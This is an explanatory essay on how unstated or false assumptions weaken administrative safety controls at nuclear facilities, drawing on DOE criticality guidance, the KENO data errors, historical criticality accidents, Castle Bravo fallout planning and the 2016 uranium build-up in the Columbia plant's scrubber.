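# Unstated Assumptions That Undermine Administrative Safety Controls in High-Hazard Industries

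## Administrative controls and the analysis they rest on

An administrative control is a safety measure that depends on people following a written rule, limit or procedure. For example, a rule might cap the mass of uranium in a container or set how often someone must open a duct and look inside. Nuclear plants, chemical works, waste sites and airlines all use many of these controls. Each rule has a basis, which consists of the calculations, evidence and assumptions that justify it. An assumption is something the analysis treats as true but does not itself control, for example that only traces of uranium ever reach the duct.

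An administrative control relies on the assumptions in the analysis behind it. If one of those assumptions was wrong from the start, or stopped being true when the plant changed, people can follow the rule perfectly and still be unprotected. Watching the work and reading the logs is a fairly easy way to check whether people follow the rule, but it may not reveal that the rule fails to protect them.

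The US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants and cleanup sites, reviewed 91 "specific administrative controls" at eight locations for its *Independent Assessment of Specific Administrative Controls for Nuclear Safety* (2024). DOE uses this term for rules so important that equipment doing the same job would carry a formal safety classification. The reviewers judged that the contractors knew and carried out all 91 adequately. However, the evaluation or the performance criteria were inadequate for 16 of the rules, and 21 relied on equipment that nobody had identified or evaluated for a safety classification of its own. The reviewers saw no imminent danger, and many of their other criticisms concerned format, because the missing information was elsewhere in the safety documents. The finding about the 16 rules does not show that the operations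 were unsafe, but it does mean that good performance by the workforce was weak evidence of protection.

### Engineered and administrative controls

The alternative to a rule is an engineered control, a safety measure built into equipment. A passive control works just by being there, like a tank too narrow for a chain reaction or a rack with room for only three containers. An active control has to operate at the right moment, like a valve that closes when a sensor trips.

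*Guidelines for Preparing Criticality Safety Evaluations at Department of Energy Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities* (McKamy, Reynolds and Wilson, 2007) ranks passive controls first, active controls second and administrative controls last because of the "inherent uncertainty of human performance". A 2017 edition has since replaced this DOE standard.

DOE's *Review Guide for Criticality Safety Evaluations* (1999), now archived, shows roughly how large the department thought the gap was. Safety analysts distinguish mishaps they expect now and then from unlikely ones, which they expect no more than once in a facility's lifetime. In the guide, earthquakes, floods and fires that set off the sprinklers generally count as unlikely, but a missed signature on a checklist or a slightly overfilled container generally does not. Two such slips together can count as unlikely if they are independent, as when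 one worker signs that the valves are in the right position and a second, equally qualified worker checks them at a different time.

Rules also vary in how specific they are. DOE's *Specific Administrative Controls* (2016) follows federal regulation in using "administrative controls" broadly enough to include record-keeping and management. The 2024 reviewers looked at 61 of these general controls and found that sites had wrongly credited 29 of them with reducing a particular risk. In the worst case, without the credit for one general program, the calculated dose to workers after an earthquake would exceed the department's threshold by thousands of rem, when a few hundred rem at once is enough to kill.

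The ranking covers how dependably each kind of control performs its function, but not whether that function was the right one. Engineered controls also rest on analysis, and a narrow tank is safe only for the liquids its designers considered. A good passive feature does reduce the number of assumptions that have to stay true, because it works whatever the operator does.

### Criticality and double contingency

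Criticality is a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and criticality safety is the work of preventing accidental ones. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a federal body that oversees safety at DOE's defense sites, warns in *Preventing Accidents Involving Nuclear Chain Reactions that can be Fatal to Workers* that the burst of radiation can kill nearby workers.

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape, some are absorbed by other nuclei without splitting them, and some split more uranium nuclei. The multiplication factor, k-effective, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. If k-effective is below 1, the system is subcritical and the chain dies out. At exactly 1 the system is critical, and above 1 the chain grows. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, about 6 remain after a hundred generations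 at 0.95, compared with about 130,000 at 1.05.

Four properties of the material do most of the work:

- **Mass.** In a larger lump, a neutron is more likely to hit a nucleus before it reaches the surface.
- **Shape.** A sphere has the least surface for its volume and so loses the fewest neutrons. A thin slab or a narrow cylinder loses many, which is why a sufficiently narrow tank can be safe at any height.
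- **Moderation.** Slow neutrons split fissile nuclei most readily, as IAEA's *Criticality Safety in the Handling of Fissile Material*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes in its definition of "fissile". Light nuclei, above all the hydrogen in water, slow neutrons down. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal needs roughly 50 kilograms to go critical. Mixed with the right amount of water and surrounded by more water, roughly 800 grams of uranium-235 will do.
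- **Concentration.** Too much water absorbs more neutrons than it helps. Below about 11 grams of uranium-235 per liter, a uniform solution in ordinary water stays subcritical in any quantity. It does not stay that way if the uranium settles out or the water evaporates.

Surroundings count as well. Water or concrete next to a container reflects neutrons back in, and two containers side by side exchange them.

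The field's main design rule is double contingency, under which at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes, called contingencies, must occur before criticality is possible. McKamy and colleagues explain that the intent is to control two separate properties, such as mass and moderation, but that the national standard recommends double contingency without requiring it because some processes allow control of only one. Whether a change is "unlikely" is a matter of engineering judgment, since the statistics needed to calculate its probability seldom exist.

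The requirement that contingencies be independent is hard to meet. DOE's review guide tells reviewers to check that two contingencies do not both depend on the same laboratory sample, because one bad sample would then bring on both. A wrong assumption shared by both would have the same effect, and it is harder to spot because it is neither a piece of equipment nor a step in a procedure. The guide also repeats a remark from the 1998 edition of the national standard that the few criticality accidents in industrial operations had come from failing to anticipate conditions, and none from a faulty calculation of k-effective. That record suggests that the danger lies in the assumptions behind the calculations rather than in the calculations themselves.

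### One mass limit from hazard to operator

A hypothetical but ordinary rule for a glovebox allows one container at a time, holding at most 350 grams of uranium-235. A glovebox is a sealed workbench that operators reach into through built-in gloves.

The hazard is that someone puts in too much fissile material and starts a chain reaction. A criticality engineer must decide how large that mistake could credibly be. DOE's review guide calls for a specific error, "double batching" rather than a vague "overbatch", because small overfills will happen and only a large one can count as unlikely. The engineer therefore assumes a double batch, 700 grams in total.

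The engineer then calculates the margin. With 800 grams as the smallest critical mass in water, 700 grams is a little under 90% of it, and 90% is the guide's rule-of-thumb ceiling for conditions after a contingency. The engineer wrote everything up to this point and can see it, but a number borrowed from another source may rest on assumptions the engineer can't see. The preface to *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Thomas, 1978), a handbook of subcritical limits, explains that the previous edition was deliberately conservative and that users of the new one must add their own safety factors. An engineer who took a limit from the 1978 edition, assuming it was as conservative as the 1961 edition, would lose the margin without making an arithmetic error.

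The calculation assumes that no uranium is left in the glovebox from earlier work, that the scale reads correctly, and that the material is not plutonium, which goes critical at a smaller mass. An independent reviewer can see the assumptions that the engineer wrote down. An unstated assumption is one that the analysis needs but does not record as an assumption, so nobody has the job of checking it, and the reviewer would have to notice that it is missing. According to the review guide, a reviewer who does a desk review without knowing the plant can confirm only that the document is internally consistent.

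This analysis produces the limit of 350 grams. Flow-down is the transfer of a requirement from the analysis into procedures, signs, training and equipment. An assumption is included only if somebody has first turned it into a requirement. For example, the assumption that the scale is accurate must become an instruction, such as "Check the scale against a test weight each morning", before it can go into a procedure. The manager who receives the limit sees a number and a reference to the document it came from.

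McKamy and colleagues offer sample procedural controls against a double batch: weighing the material, checking the mass again before moving it, having a second operator verify it, and going over the limits before the job. A procedure writer can look up the reasons for these steps. In *UPF Criticality Safety Evaluation (CSE) Writer's Guide*, Bartholomay (2022) asks engineers on the Uranium Processing Facility project in Tennessee to write clearly enough that people who did not do the analysis would reach the same conclusion about the controls. This is the right aim, but reaching the same conclusion is a lot to ask of a busy procedure writer, given that the guide's sample revision log describes a 206-page document. Errors also arise before the procedure writer starts. According to DOE's review guide, the most typical mistake in an evaluation's list of controls is to drop one that the analysis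 relied on or add one that it never called for.

The sign on the glovebox reduces the rule to one line. The operator has the sign, the procedure and whatever the training covered, but none of these includes the 800 grams, the double batch or the clean glovebox.

The person who can see an assumption fail is usually not the person who knows it is an assumption. An operator at the glovebox may notice residue in the corners or a new plastic liner without any way of knowing that either matters. The criticality engineer would know at once, but works in an office elsewhere. A review of criticality safety on DOE's website calls for criticality engineers to spend more time on the process floor, partly to hear from operators. This remedy seems modest, but it addresses the right problem.

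### Bounding assumptions and assumptions that must hold

Many assumptions don't need monitoring because they are bounding, meaning that the analyst assumes a condition at least as bad as anything the plant could produce and shows that the system is still safe. For the 350-gram limit, the engineer assumed optimum moderation, the amount of water that maximizes k-effective, so an operator who spills water into the glovebox does not reduce the safety margin in the calculation.

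Other assumptions must stay true in the plant. The calculation determines which ones, as an example in DOE's review guide shows. A glovebox has a drain in the floor to stop solution from collecting. If the calculation shows that the box stays subcritical even when completely flooded, safety does not depend on the drain. If it shows that more than 2 inches of solution on the floor would go critical, a working drain is essential, and the evaluation has to require both the drain and its regular inspection.

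The guide's test is to assume that a quantity is infinite. If the system would still be subcritical, a discrepancy in that quantity does not affect safety. For a ring-shaped solution tank, height passes this test for practical purposes, but the ring's thickness does not.

The same tank also shows the opposite failure, in which a rule is broken but protection remains intact. Suppose the evaluation describes the ring as 1.5 inches thick, plus or minus an eighth of an inch, and somebody copies that into a limit. A ring measured at 1.7 inches then counts as a safety infraction, although an isolated tank would stay subcritical with a ring up to just over 3 inches thick. The guide calls this an "infraction trap" and warns that such trivial requirements damage the safety program's credibility and hide more serious problems. Turning every assumption into a rule is therefore not a solution. The 3-inch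 figure sounds reassuring, but it also rests on assumptions, since it holds only for an isolated tank of uranyl nitrate solution at no more than 400 grams per liter.

Bounding assumptions can mislead in this way because they cover less than they seem to. Assuming optimum moderation by water covers every possible amount of water, but not polyethylene, a common plastic that is denser in hydrogen than water, or beryllium, which reflects neutrons better. DOE's *Facility Safety* (2026), the order that currently requires sites to show that their processes stay subcritical in normal and credible abnormal conditions, addresses a version of this problem. It uses standard mass limits to decide which facilities need a criticality program, and requires sites to adjust those limits where a process could credibly involve something more effective than ordinary water. This is why the new plastic liner matters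 in the glovebox example. Estimates of how much material can collect somewhere can also mislead, since an analyst may present a prediction as a pessimistic bound. For example, an air scrubber at the Columbia fuel plant in South Carolina collected far more uranium than its analysis had assumed.

A plant is sometimes safe for a reason nobody has written down. *Assessment of the Risk Resulting from a Potential Safety Noncompliance* (2025), a manual for inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial fuel plants, tells them to give no credit for such "as-found" conditions. If a control failed while only a little uranium was present, but the procedures allowed much more, inspectors do not count the small amount in the plant's favor. The manual notes that there is always some physical reason an accident did not happen, and that the question is whether the licensee was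 ensuring it. This strict approach can make an event look worse than it was, but a regulator seems to have little alternative, since the next batch may be larger.

Many industries bring the whole chain of reasoning together in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. DOE's near equivalent is the documented safety analysis, which describes the conditions and boundaries within which a facility can operate safely, along with the hazard controls. The safety conclusions in both documents hold only if certain conditions are met, including any assumptions that nobody listed. If an assumption isn't listed, a reader can't tell from the document alone whether the plant meets it.

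## How a control stays in force after its basis has failed

A safety rule stays in force after the reasoning behind it fails. Operators keep following the limit posted on a glovebox, for example, until someone finds the problem and changes the limit. The basis can fail in at least five ways: someone makes an error in a calculation or its inputs, a condition arises that nobody anticipated, the process changes gradually, a requirement is lost during flow-down, or a check relies on the assumption it should test. Real cases often combine several.

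### An example of each failure

A calculation error can reach many plants at once if they share software. NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-26* (1991) alerted fuel plants to errors in data used with KENO, then the dominant program for criticality calculations in the US fuel industry. KENO estimates k-effective by following simulated neutrons through a model of the equipment, using a library of cross sections, which measure how likely a neutron is to interact with each kind of nucleus. The developers supplied one library only for running the sample problems in the manual, and they left known errors in it because they never meant anyone to use it for safety work. Many plants were using it for safety work anyway. When one plant rechecked an evaluation with better data, it found that the original had put k-effective 3% too low, and it didn't look for larger errors. With a 3% error, a calculated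 value of 0.95 would really be about 0.98, which is still subcritical but has less than half the margin.

Before the criticality accident at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee in June 1958, workers had dismantled and cleaned a bank of storage vessels whose shape kept their contents subcritical. After reassembling the vessels, they were to test them for leaks with water and drain the water into a 55-gallon drum. This procedure was safe as long as the vessels held only water, which depended on a valve to keep uranium solution out. Nobody anticipated that solution would seep through the valve before the test. When the vessels were drained, the solution came out ahead of the water, and the drum, which did not have a safe shape, went critical with about 2.1 kilograms of uranium-235 inside. Eight people received significant radiation doses, five of them severe. Afterwards the plant isolated vessels by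 physically disconnecting the pipes instead of relying on valves.

Gradual change is harder to notice because no single step seems to call for a new analysis. At a workshop recorded in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Operational and Regulatory Aspects of Criticality Safety* (2016), Fredrik Johansson described how operating conditions at Clab, Sweden's store for spent nuclear fuel, had changed over 30 years. The session's summary recommends periodically redoing the original analyses in full, since gradual changes don't alert managers to gaps in safety. Uranium can also build up unnoticed, as it did in the Columbia scrubber. The accountants who track nuclear material may be best placed to notice, because uranium that has collected in a duct is missing from their books. NRC's *Information Notice 2005-05* (2005) raised a safety concern about plants where these accountants and the criticality staff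 had no established way of communicating.

Flow-down can fail long after the original paperwork is complete. Under DOE's 1999 review guide, reviewers look for links between an evaluation's controls and the plant's systems for maintenance and buying spare parts, so that nobody alters a safety feature by accident. Suppose an evaluation relies on a vessel being 5 inches wide, and this requirement reaches the original drawing but not the purchasing department. Years later a buyer replaces the vessel with a 6-inch one that has the same pressure rating. Operators still follow the unchanged filling procedure correctly, although the evaluation assumed a 5-inch vessel. Similarly, the restriction of the KENO library to sample problems never reached many of the people doing safety calculations.

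In the KENO case, a check could also share the fault it was meant to detect. The developers included the faulty library in a newer software package partly so that users could check past calculations with the current version of the program. Anyone who did so would have run the new code on the same faulty data, got much the same wrong answer and taken it as confirmation. The plant that discovered the 3% error had instead used the full package, which prepares its own data. NRC thought that a comparison with suitable experiments would probably have exposed the error earlier.

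### Why compliance audits miss all five

A compliance audit compares what people do with what they are required to do. If a limit comes from a faulty calculation, the auditor confirms that every container is below the wrong number. If nobody anticipated a condition, the auditor has no requirement to compare the work with. A process can change slowly and still meet the same written limits every day. An auditor who starts from the procedure can't see that it is missing a step. If a check is circular, the auditor finds a signed record that someone performed it.

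A more ambitious audit starts from the evaluation and traces each control to the plant floor. It should find any control that was dropped along the way, but it won't reveal an assumption that the evaluation never turned into a control. To find the other failures, somebody has to question the analysis itself. *Nuclear Criticality Safety Evaluations and Analyses* (2005), a draft NRC procedure, gives this job to inspectors, who must decide whether an evaluation makes appropriate assumptions and identifies appropriate accident scenarios, as well as whether it meets the license.

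Even a technical review has trouble catching scenarios that an evaluation leaves out. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Review* (2025) examined evaluations from three large DOE sites and found that analysts dealt adequately with the scenarios they had identified as credible. If analysts overlook a credible scenario, however, they don't analyze it. Many of the Board staff's questions were about whether a particular scenario was credible, and the staff suggested that sites record more of the scenarios their teams had considered. They also urged sites to shift from monitoring compliance to monitoring whether the programs work.

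The staff also said that when an operator breaks a rule, the root cause may be how someone defined the job, analyzed the hazard or put the control in place. A site that blames the operator for every infraction would retrain the operator and leave the faulty analysis uncorrected.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The usual explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel, as inert, but it reacted and made the explosion more than twice as large as predicted. On this account, people were harmed because the exclusion zone had been sized for the smaller explosion and they were outside it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008),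 a paper on the reliability of risk estimates, uses the lithium explanation as a dramatic example of a model that left something out.

The yield figures are about right, but the rest of the explanation is mostly wrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives a predicted yield of 6 to 7 megatons and an actual yield of 15, while Ord and colleagues give the prediction as 4 to 8.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject the explanation that lithium-7 caused the unexpected yield. Scientists at the time did underestimate how likely lithium-7 is to produce tritium, a fusion fuel, when a fast neutron strikes it. Los Alamos raised its figure for this likelihood more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when researchers there simulated the test with modern weapons codes, lithium-7 reactions contributed little to the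 yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main US weapons design laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect errors elsewhere, perhaps in the equations describing how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Because the lithium-7 figure was wrong and the yield was a surprise, it was natural to assume that the error caused the surprise.

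The purpose of the exclusion zone is also misunderstood. According to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), the official "Danger Area", about 335 miles by 150, existed to keep foreign observers from learning the yields. Planners also knew that the explosion might be much larger than the best estimate. Eleven days before the test, the designers sent them an upper limit for safety planning that allowed for a yield of about 15 megatons.

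A separate control was meant to protect people from fallout. Before each test, the task force used the winds to mark out a sector 15 miles across at the start, 30 degrees wide and 500 miles long. Crews searched the sector for ships and aircraft, and it could not include inhabited islands. The task force followed this rule for Bravo.

The rule failed because planners assumed that the dangerous debris would form a column 15 miles wide reaching up to the stratosphere, and that any debris higher up would stay aloft until it was no longer a serious hazard. Their main evidence was a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which scientists could account for only about 5% of the debris. The rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere, but it may have fallen into the ocean, which nobody surveyed for fallout until after Bravo.

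To be cautious, the planners counted fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, included smaller particles than before, and widened the danger sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But they added no margin for the width of the cloud. Its head was 75 miles across after ten minutes and still growing, and coarse debris fell from it quickly. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching uninhabited islands at Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. About 665 island residents received excessive radiation doses.

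The summer before Bravo, one scientist reported possible fallout from the top of the 1952 cloud. The planners recorded the doubt and did not treat stratospheric trapping as proven. But they dismissed the concern because they calculated, using the wrong particle sizes, that any such fallout would take more than 12 hours to come down and would be too weak and scattered to matter.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud 45 miles wide after ten minutes, three times the width the planners had assumed. Bravo's cloud was much larger, so the extra yield must have made things worse, as they accept. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a defense agency, and much of their history defends the task force, but the cloud measurements support them on this point. After Bravo, the exclusion zone grew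 to 570,000 square miles, roughly ten times its earlier size (Nuclear Weapon Archive, 2006).

### The chance that the analysis is flawed

A safety analysis that gives a probability of harm is really giving the probability of harm if the analysis is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that the overall probability has to include the other possibility:

P(harm) = P(harm | analysis sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | analysis flawed) × P(flawed)

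The vertical bar means "given that". In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in a thousand. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

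The same arithmetic applies to administrative controls. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any plant. Two independent controls each fail once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion when they are needed to prevent an accident. They fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now add a 1% chance that both rely on a false assumption and that neither works if it is false:

P(both fail) = (0.0001 × 0.99) + (1 × 0.01) = 0.0101, or about 1 in 99

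Varying the example shows which improvements help.

| Situation | Chance that all controls fail on a demand |
|---|---|
| Two independent controls, analysis certainly sound | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% chance of a false assumption that disables one of them | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1% chance of a false assumption that disables both | about 1 in 99 |
| The same, plus a third control that needs the same assumption | about 1 in 100 |
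| Two controls, with the chance of a false assumption cut to 0.5% | about 1 in 196 |

Adding a third control that depends on the same assumption barely reduces the risk, while halving the probability that the assumption is false halves the risk. A false assumption also does far less damage if it disables only one control.

The controls fail together once in 10,000 demands if the assumption is true and every time if it is false, so nobody could observe 1 in 99 as a plant's failure rate over time. About one in 100 such plants would have no protection at all, but it could run for years with the same accident-free record as the others if no demand arose.

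To gauge how often analyses are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received the scrutiny given to the top ones. They also cite hospital studies that found drug dose errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, and consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate for risk analysts. Medical papers and drug doses are not much like criticality evaluations, so these figures suggest only that the chance of a flaw is unlikely to be as low as one in a million.

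"Probing the Improbable" divides possible flaws in an argument into flaws of theory, model and calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is gravity, the model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation is the arithmetic. Most of the failures described above are model errors, because the arithmetic can be correct even when the plant has changed since it was modelled or never matched the model.

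Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, but the flaw they document was in the safety argument for an earlier collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people had worried that the Brookhaven machine might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. A key safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays, and people can only observe a planet that has survived. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed this gap. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion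 per year, so the original conclusion held even though the argument for it was unsound.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. They accept a second objection, that no analysis can escape the problem because any new argument might also be wrong, but note that a second argument reduces the chance of error if it is independent of the first.

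The weakest part of the method is the probability of harm if the analysis is flawed, which its proponents admit nobody knows how to estimate. Estimating it is much easier for two controls with a known shared assumption, because an engineer can ask what would happen if the assumption were false. The formula therefore seems more useful for finding such dependencies than for calculating a total risk. It also gives good reason to distrust extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts how a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. A number that small has almost no effect on the total, which depends almost entirely on how likely the physicist is to be wrong.

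Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper might also be wrong. Their explanation of lithium's role in Castle Bravo was wrong, but their formula doesn't depend on that example.

### The accident record

The national standard, ANSI/ANS-8.1, notes that criticality accidents come from unanticipated conditions rather than faulty calculations, so calculation errors may seem a minor concern.

Plants that process nuclear material have reported 22 criticality accidents worldwide. The standard is correct that none came from a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst. Each accident had several causes, and none came from equipment failure alone.

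The claim about unanticipated conditions is too simple, however. In several accidents, workers departed from the procedures they had. Two accidents followed directly from mistakes in passing on laboratory results by telephone. These were input errors, although they affected an operator's decision and not a calculation of k-effective. The accident at Los Alamos in December 1958 involved gradual change as well as a departure from the plan. Plutonium had probably been collecting in the tanks and pipes for seven and a half years, and workers combined residues from four vessels in one large tank when they should have emptied and cleaned each vessel separately. The tank went critical when an operator started the stirrer, and he died 36 hours later.

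Engineered controls could also rest on bad assumptions. At Windscale in England in 1970, a trap in a pipe, installed for safety, kept 40 liters of organic solvent from draining out of a vessel. The solvent then extracted plutonium from each batch of solution that passed through, until the vessel briefly went critical.

The absence of calculation errors is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Most of the accidents happened before plants assigned criticality specialists to help operators, so in many cases there may have been no detailed calculation to get wrong. Only five of the 22 happened in 1970 or later. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last one in the United States to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. Even if calculation errors caused one accident in eight, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 22 accidents.

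Calculation errors do turn up while controls are in force. NRC warned in 1991 that a large number of existing evaluations might rest on the faulty KENO library. NRC's *Information Notices* (2005) include one about a possible non-conservative error in how a version of KENO modeled shapes, and another about criticality limits so large that they failed to provide double contingency. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *SCALE User Notice* (2018) describes another problem with the same version. The manual restricted certain reflecting boundaries to box-shaped models, but the program did not check for this, so a user who broke the rule could get a k-effective that was too low and receive no warning.

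None of these errors is known to have caused an accident, possibly because they were small. A system with a calculated k-effective of 0.95 would remain subcritical even with the 3% error of 1991. But a margin meant to absorb errors of a few percent would not protect against a change as large as the one in the Los Alamos tank, which held about 3 kilograms of plutonium, roughly 30 times the normal 0.1 kilograms.

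## Uranium build-up at the Columbia fuel plant

The Westinghouse plant near Columbia, South Carolina, makes fuel for nuclear power stations. It converts uranium hexafluoride gas into uranium dioxide powder by a wet chemical process and presses the powder into pellets. Fumes and dust from this work pass through an air scrubber called S-1030, which sprays them with water. The uranium that workers removed from one section of the scrubber in 2016 was about three times the amount permitted there. There was no chain reaction and nobody was hurt. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Augmented Inspection Team Report No. 70-1151/2016-007* (2016) is the fullest account. The inspectors identified four false assumptions behind the scrubber's controls.

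Air enters the scrubber through an elbow and slows down in a wide section called the inlet transition. It then passes through a vessel filled with loose packing, which spreads the spray over a larger surface. These sections are too big for their shape to prevent criticality, and the spray keeps them wet, so the plant could prevent it only by keeping the amount of uranium small.

### The new limit in 2009

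The scrubber started up in May 2002, replacing an older one, and Westinghouse rerouted more exhaust streams to it over the following years. Harrison and Smith, who served on the team that reviewed the NRC's own performance, note in *Perceived Low Risk Processes Can Be Important* that the scrubber's designers had expected acidic fumes, but many of the later streams contained ammonia. In June 2005 the plant also removed the filters from some ovens that fed the scrubber, without evaluating the effect downstream.

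A clean-out in 2006 removed 23 kg of uranium from the packing, and the transition held more than 29 kg. Another clean-out in early May 2009 also removed material high in uranium. Neither build-up broke a rule, because the limit at the time was 1,956 kg.

On June 18, 2009, six weeks after that second clean-out, Westinghouse adopted a new criticality safety evaluation, the document that shows an operation stays subcritical and lists the required controls. It cut the limit by a factor of 67, to 29 kg of uranium in the transition, and set separate limits of 20.82 kg for the packing and 36.5 kg for the elbow. The 29 kg limit is the smallest amount of uranium that could go critical as a sphere of uranium dioxide and water, mixed in the proportions most favorable to criticality and surrounded by a good neutron reflector. The limit therefore provided a safety margin because dust in a scrubber doesn't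 normally form a sphere.

The amounts found in 2006 would have exceeded the new limits for both the transition and the packing, but nobody seems to have checked them against the limits.

### Four assumptions and their controls

In the new evaluation, Westinghouse assumed that little uranium powder would collect in the transition and packing, that the uranium concentration in the vessel would be low, that the air would carry few uranium particles into the ducts, and that fresh water would constantly dilute whatever arrived. The plant's license required Westinghouse to justify, document and independently review such assumptions. Westinghouse had written these four down, but as descriptions of the scrubber's normal condition rather than as assumptions, and had not validated them.

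The NRC calls the equipment and actions credited with preventing an accident "items relied on for safety". At Columbia, these items formed two lines of defense to satisfy double contingency. The first was meant to keep significant amounts of uranium out of the ducts, and the second to stop uranium from building up in the scrubber if the first failed. The table pairs each assumption with the controls that depended on it.

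| Assumption | Controls that depended on it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Only minor amounts gather in the transition and packing | Yearly visual inspection, with removal of anything thicker than a surface coating | Both sections went over their limits |
| Uranium concentration in the vessel is low | Two independent monthly samples of the liquid, with action at 1 gram of uranium per liter | Most of the uranium was solid, so the samples missed it |
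| Few particles enter the ducts | Physical barriers such as air gaps, overflows and a 28-inch vertical rise; duct inspections and radiation surveys | Inspectors at the plant kept finding deposits in the ducts |
| Fresh water constantly dilutes the uranium | The same monthly samples, which suit a concentration that can rise only slowly | The plant had stopped continuously draining off used spray water in February 2009, which helped insoluble compounds form |

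The sprays in the transition and packing, and the monthly samples, also relied on a fifth assumption, that the uranium would dissolve. NRC mentions it under the individual controls but leaves it out of the list of four. Separately, the nozzles in the transition didn't point where the evaluation required.

The two lines of defense were not fully independent, because both assumed that little uranium would reach the scrubber. The second, a clean-out, was meant for a scrubber that had already received a lot of uranium, but Westinghouse scheduled it yearly because it expected very little. The company's hazard analysis covered sudden accumulations, leaks and changes in the spray, but not slow build-up.

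The evaluation stated that workers determined the mass of uranium in the transition and packing at each annual inspection, which could have exposed the error within a year. The procedures didn't consistently require this check, and the criticality staff who reviewed the evaluation didn't confirm that anyone was doing it.

### Seven years of warnings

In December 2009, six months after the new limit took effect, the plant recorded a significant accumulation in the duct just before the scrubber. Staff traced most of it to the exhaust from the calciners, the furnaces that help turn the wet product into powder. They cleaned equipment, replaced the packing and trained operators to leave the water on, but didn't make sure the scrubber still met its safety basis.

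Quarterly inspections of the ducts kept finding material, including a wet green puddle an inch and a half deep in August 2014 and 64 kg of build-up in the ducts leading to the scrubber in March 2015. The evaluation required workers to remove anything more than a light dusting and report its weight to the criticality staff. Most of the procedures asked for samples, but the results went to the staff who account for nuclear material. The procedures required a call to the criticality staff only above 19 kg, and even the 64 kg finding did not reach them.

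In April 2015 the plant revised its procedure for cleaning the scrubber and added a note that the trapped powder was typically 45% to 48% uranium. At that concentration, about 60 kg of powder is enough to reach the 29 kg limit. The operators who cleaned the scrubber didn't know the limit, and the criticality engineers still assumed the scrubber held little uranium. Westinghouse revised the evaluation that September because the scrubber was getting a different water supply, but did not change the assumptions.

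### The 2016 clean-out

In late April 2016, operators were pressure-washing the transition when a slab of about 20 kg fell from the top. The process engineer told them to keep washing because the material would dissolve. Two weeks later, the operators reported that it had not dissolved and were again told to continue.

The annual clean-out began on May 28 and filled 36 buckets. On May 30 the laboratory reported that the first seven samples were 41% to 62% uranium. The next day a criticality engineer judged that the material still in the center of the transition, which workers had estimated at five to seven buckets, did not threaten the 29 kg limit. The engineer didn't count the 43 kg of material that workers had already removed from the sides. Harrison and Smith write that this engineer was unaware of the sample results, but according to the NRC's inspectors, the process engineer had relayed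 them on May 30.

The plant restarted the scrubber on June 2. By then the process engineer had results for all the samples, which clearly showed that the transition had exceeded its limit. Staff still believed that the material was mostly fluoride, so they concluded that the samples were unrepresentative and looked for a better method of analysis. They distrusted the laboratory partly because samples of the scrubber liquid had shown little uranium. That check was circular, because sampling the liquid could detect only uranium that had dissolved. The accounting staff also learned of the material on June 1, but they had finished the annual inventory a few days earlier, so they entered the material in the next year's books.

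Senior managers learned of the problem on July 13. The next day the plant shut the scrubber down and notified NRC, six weeks after it had enough information to do so. It restarted the scrubber on July 20 without a full inspection of the packing, because the side facing the transition looked clean. On July 28 managers shut it down again for a thorough inspection, which found that the packing section had probably exceeded its limit too.

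### How much uranium was there

The usual figures for the transition are 197 kg of material that was about 48% uranium, and 87.5 kg of uranium. These are slightly inconsistent, since 48% of 197 kg is about 95 kg.

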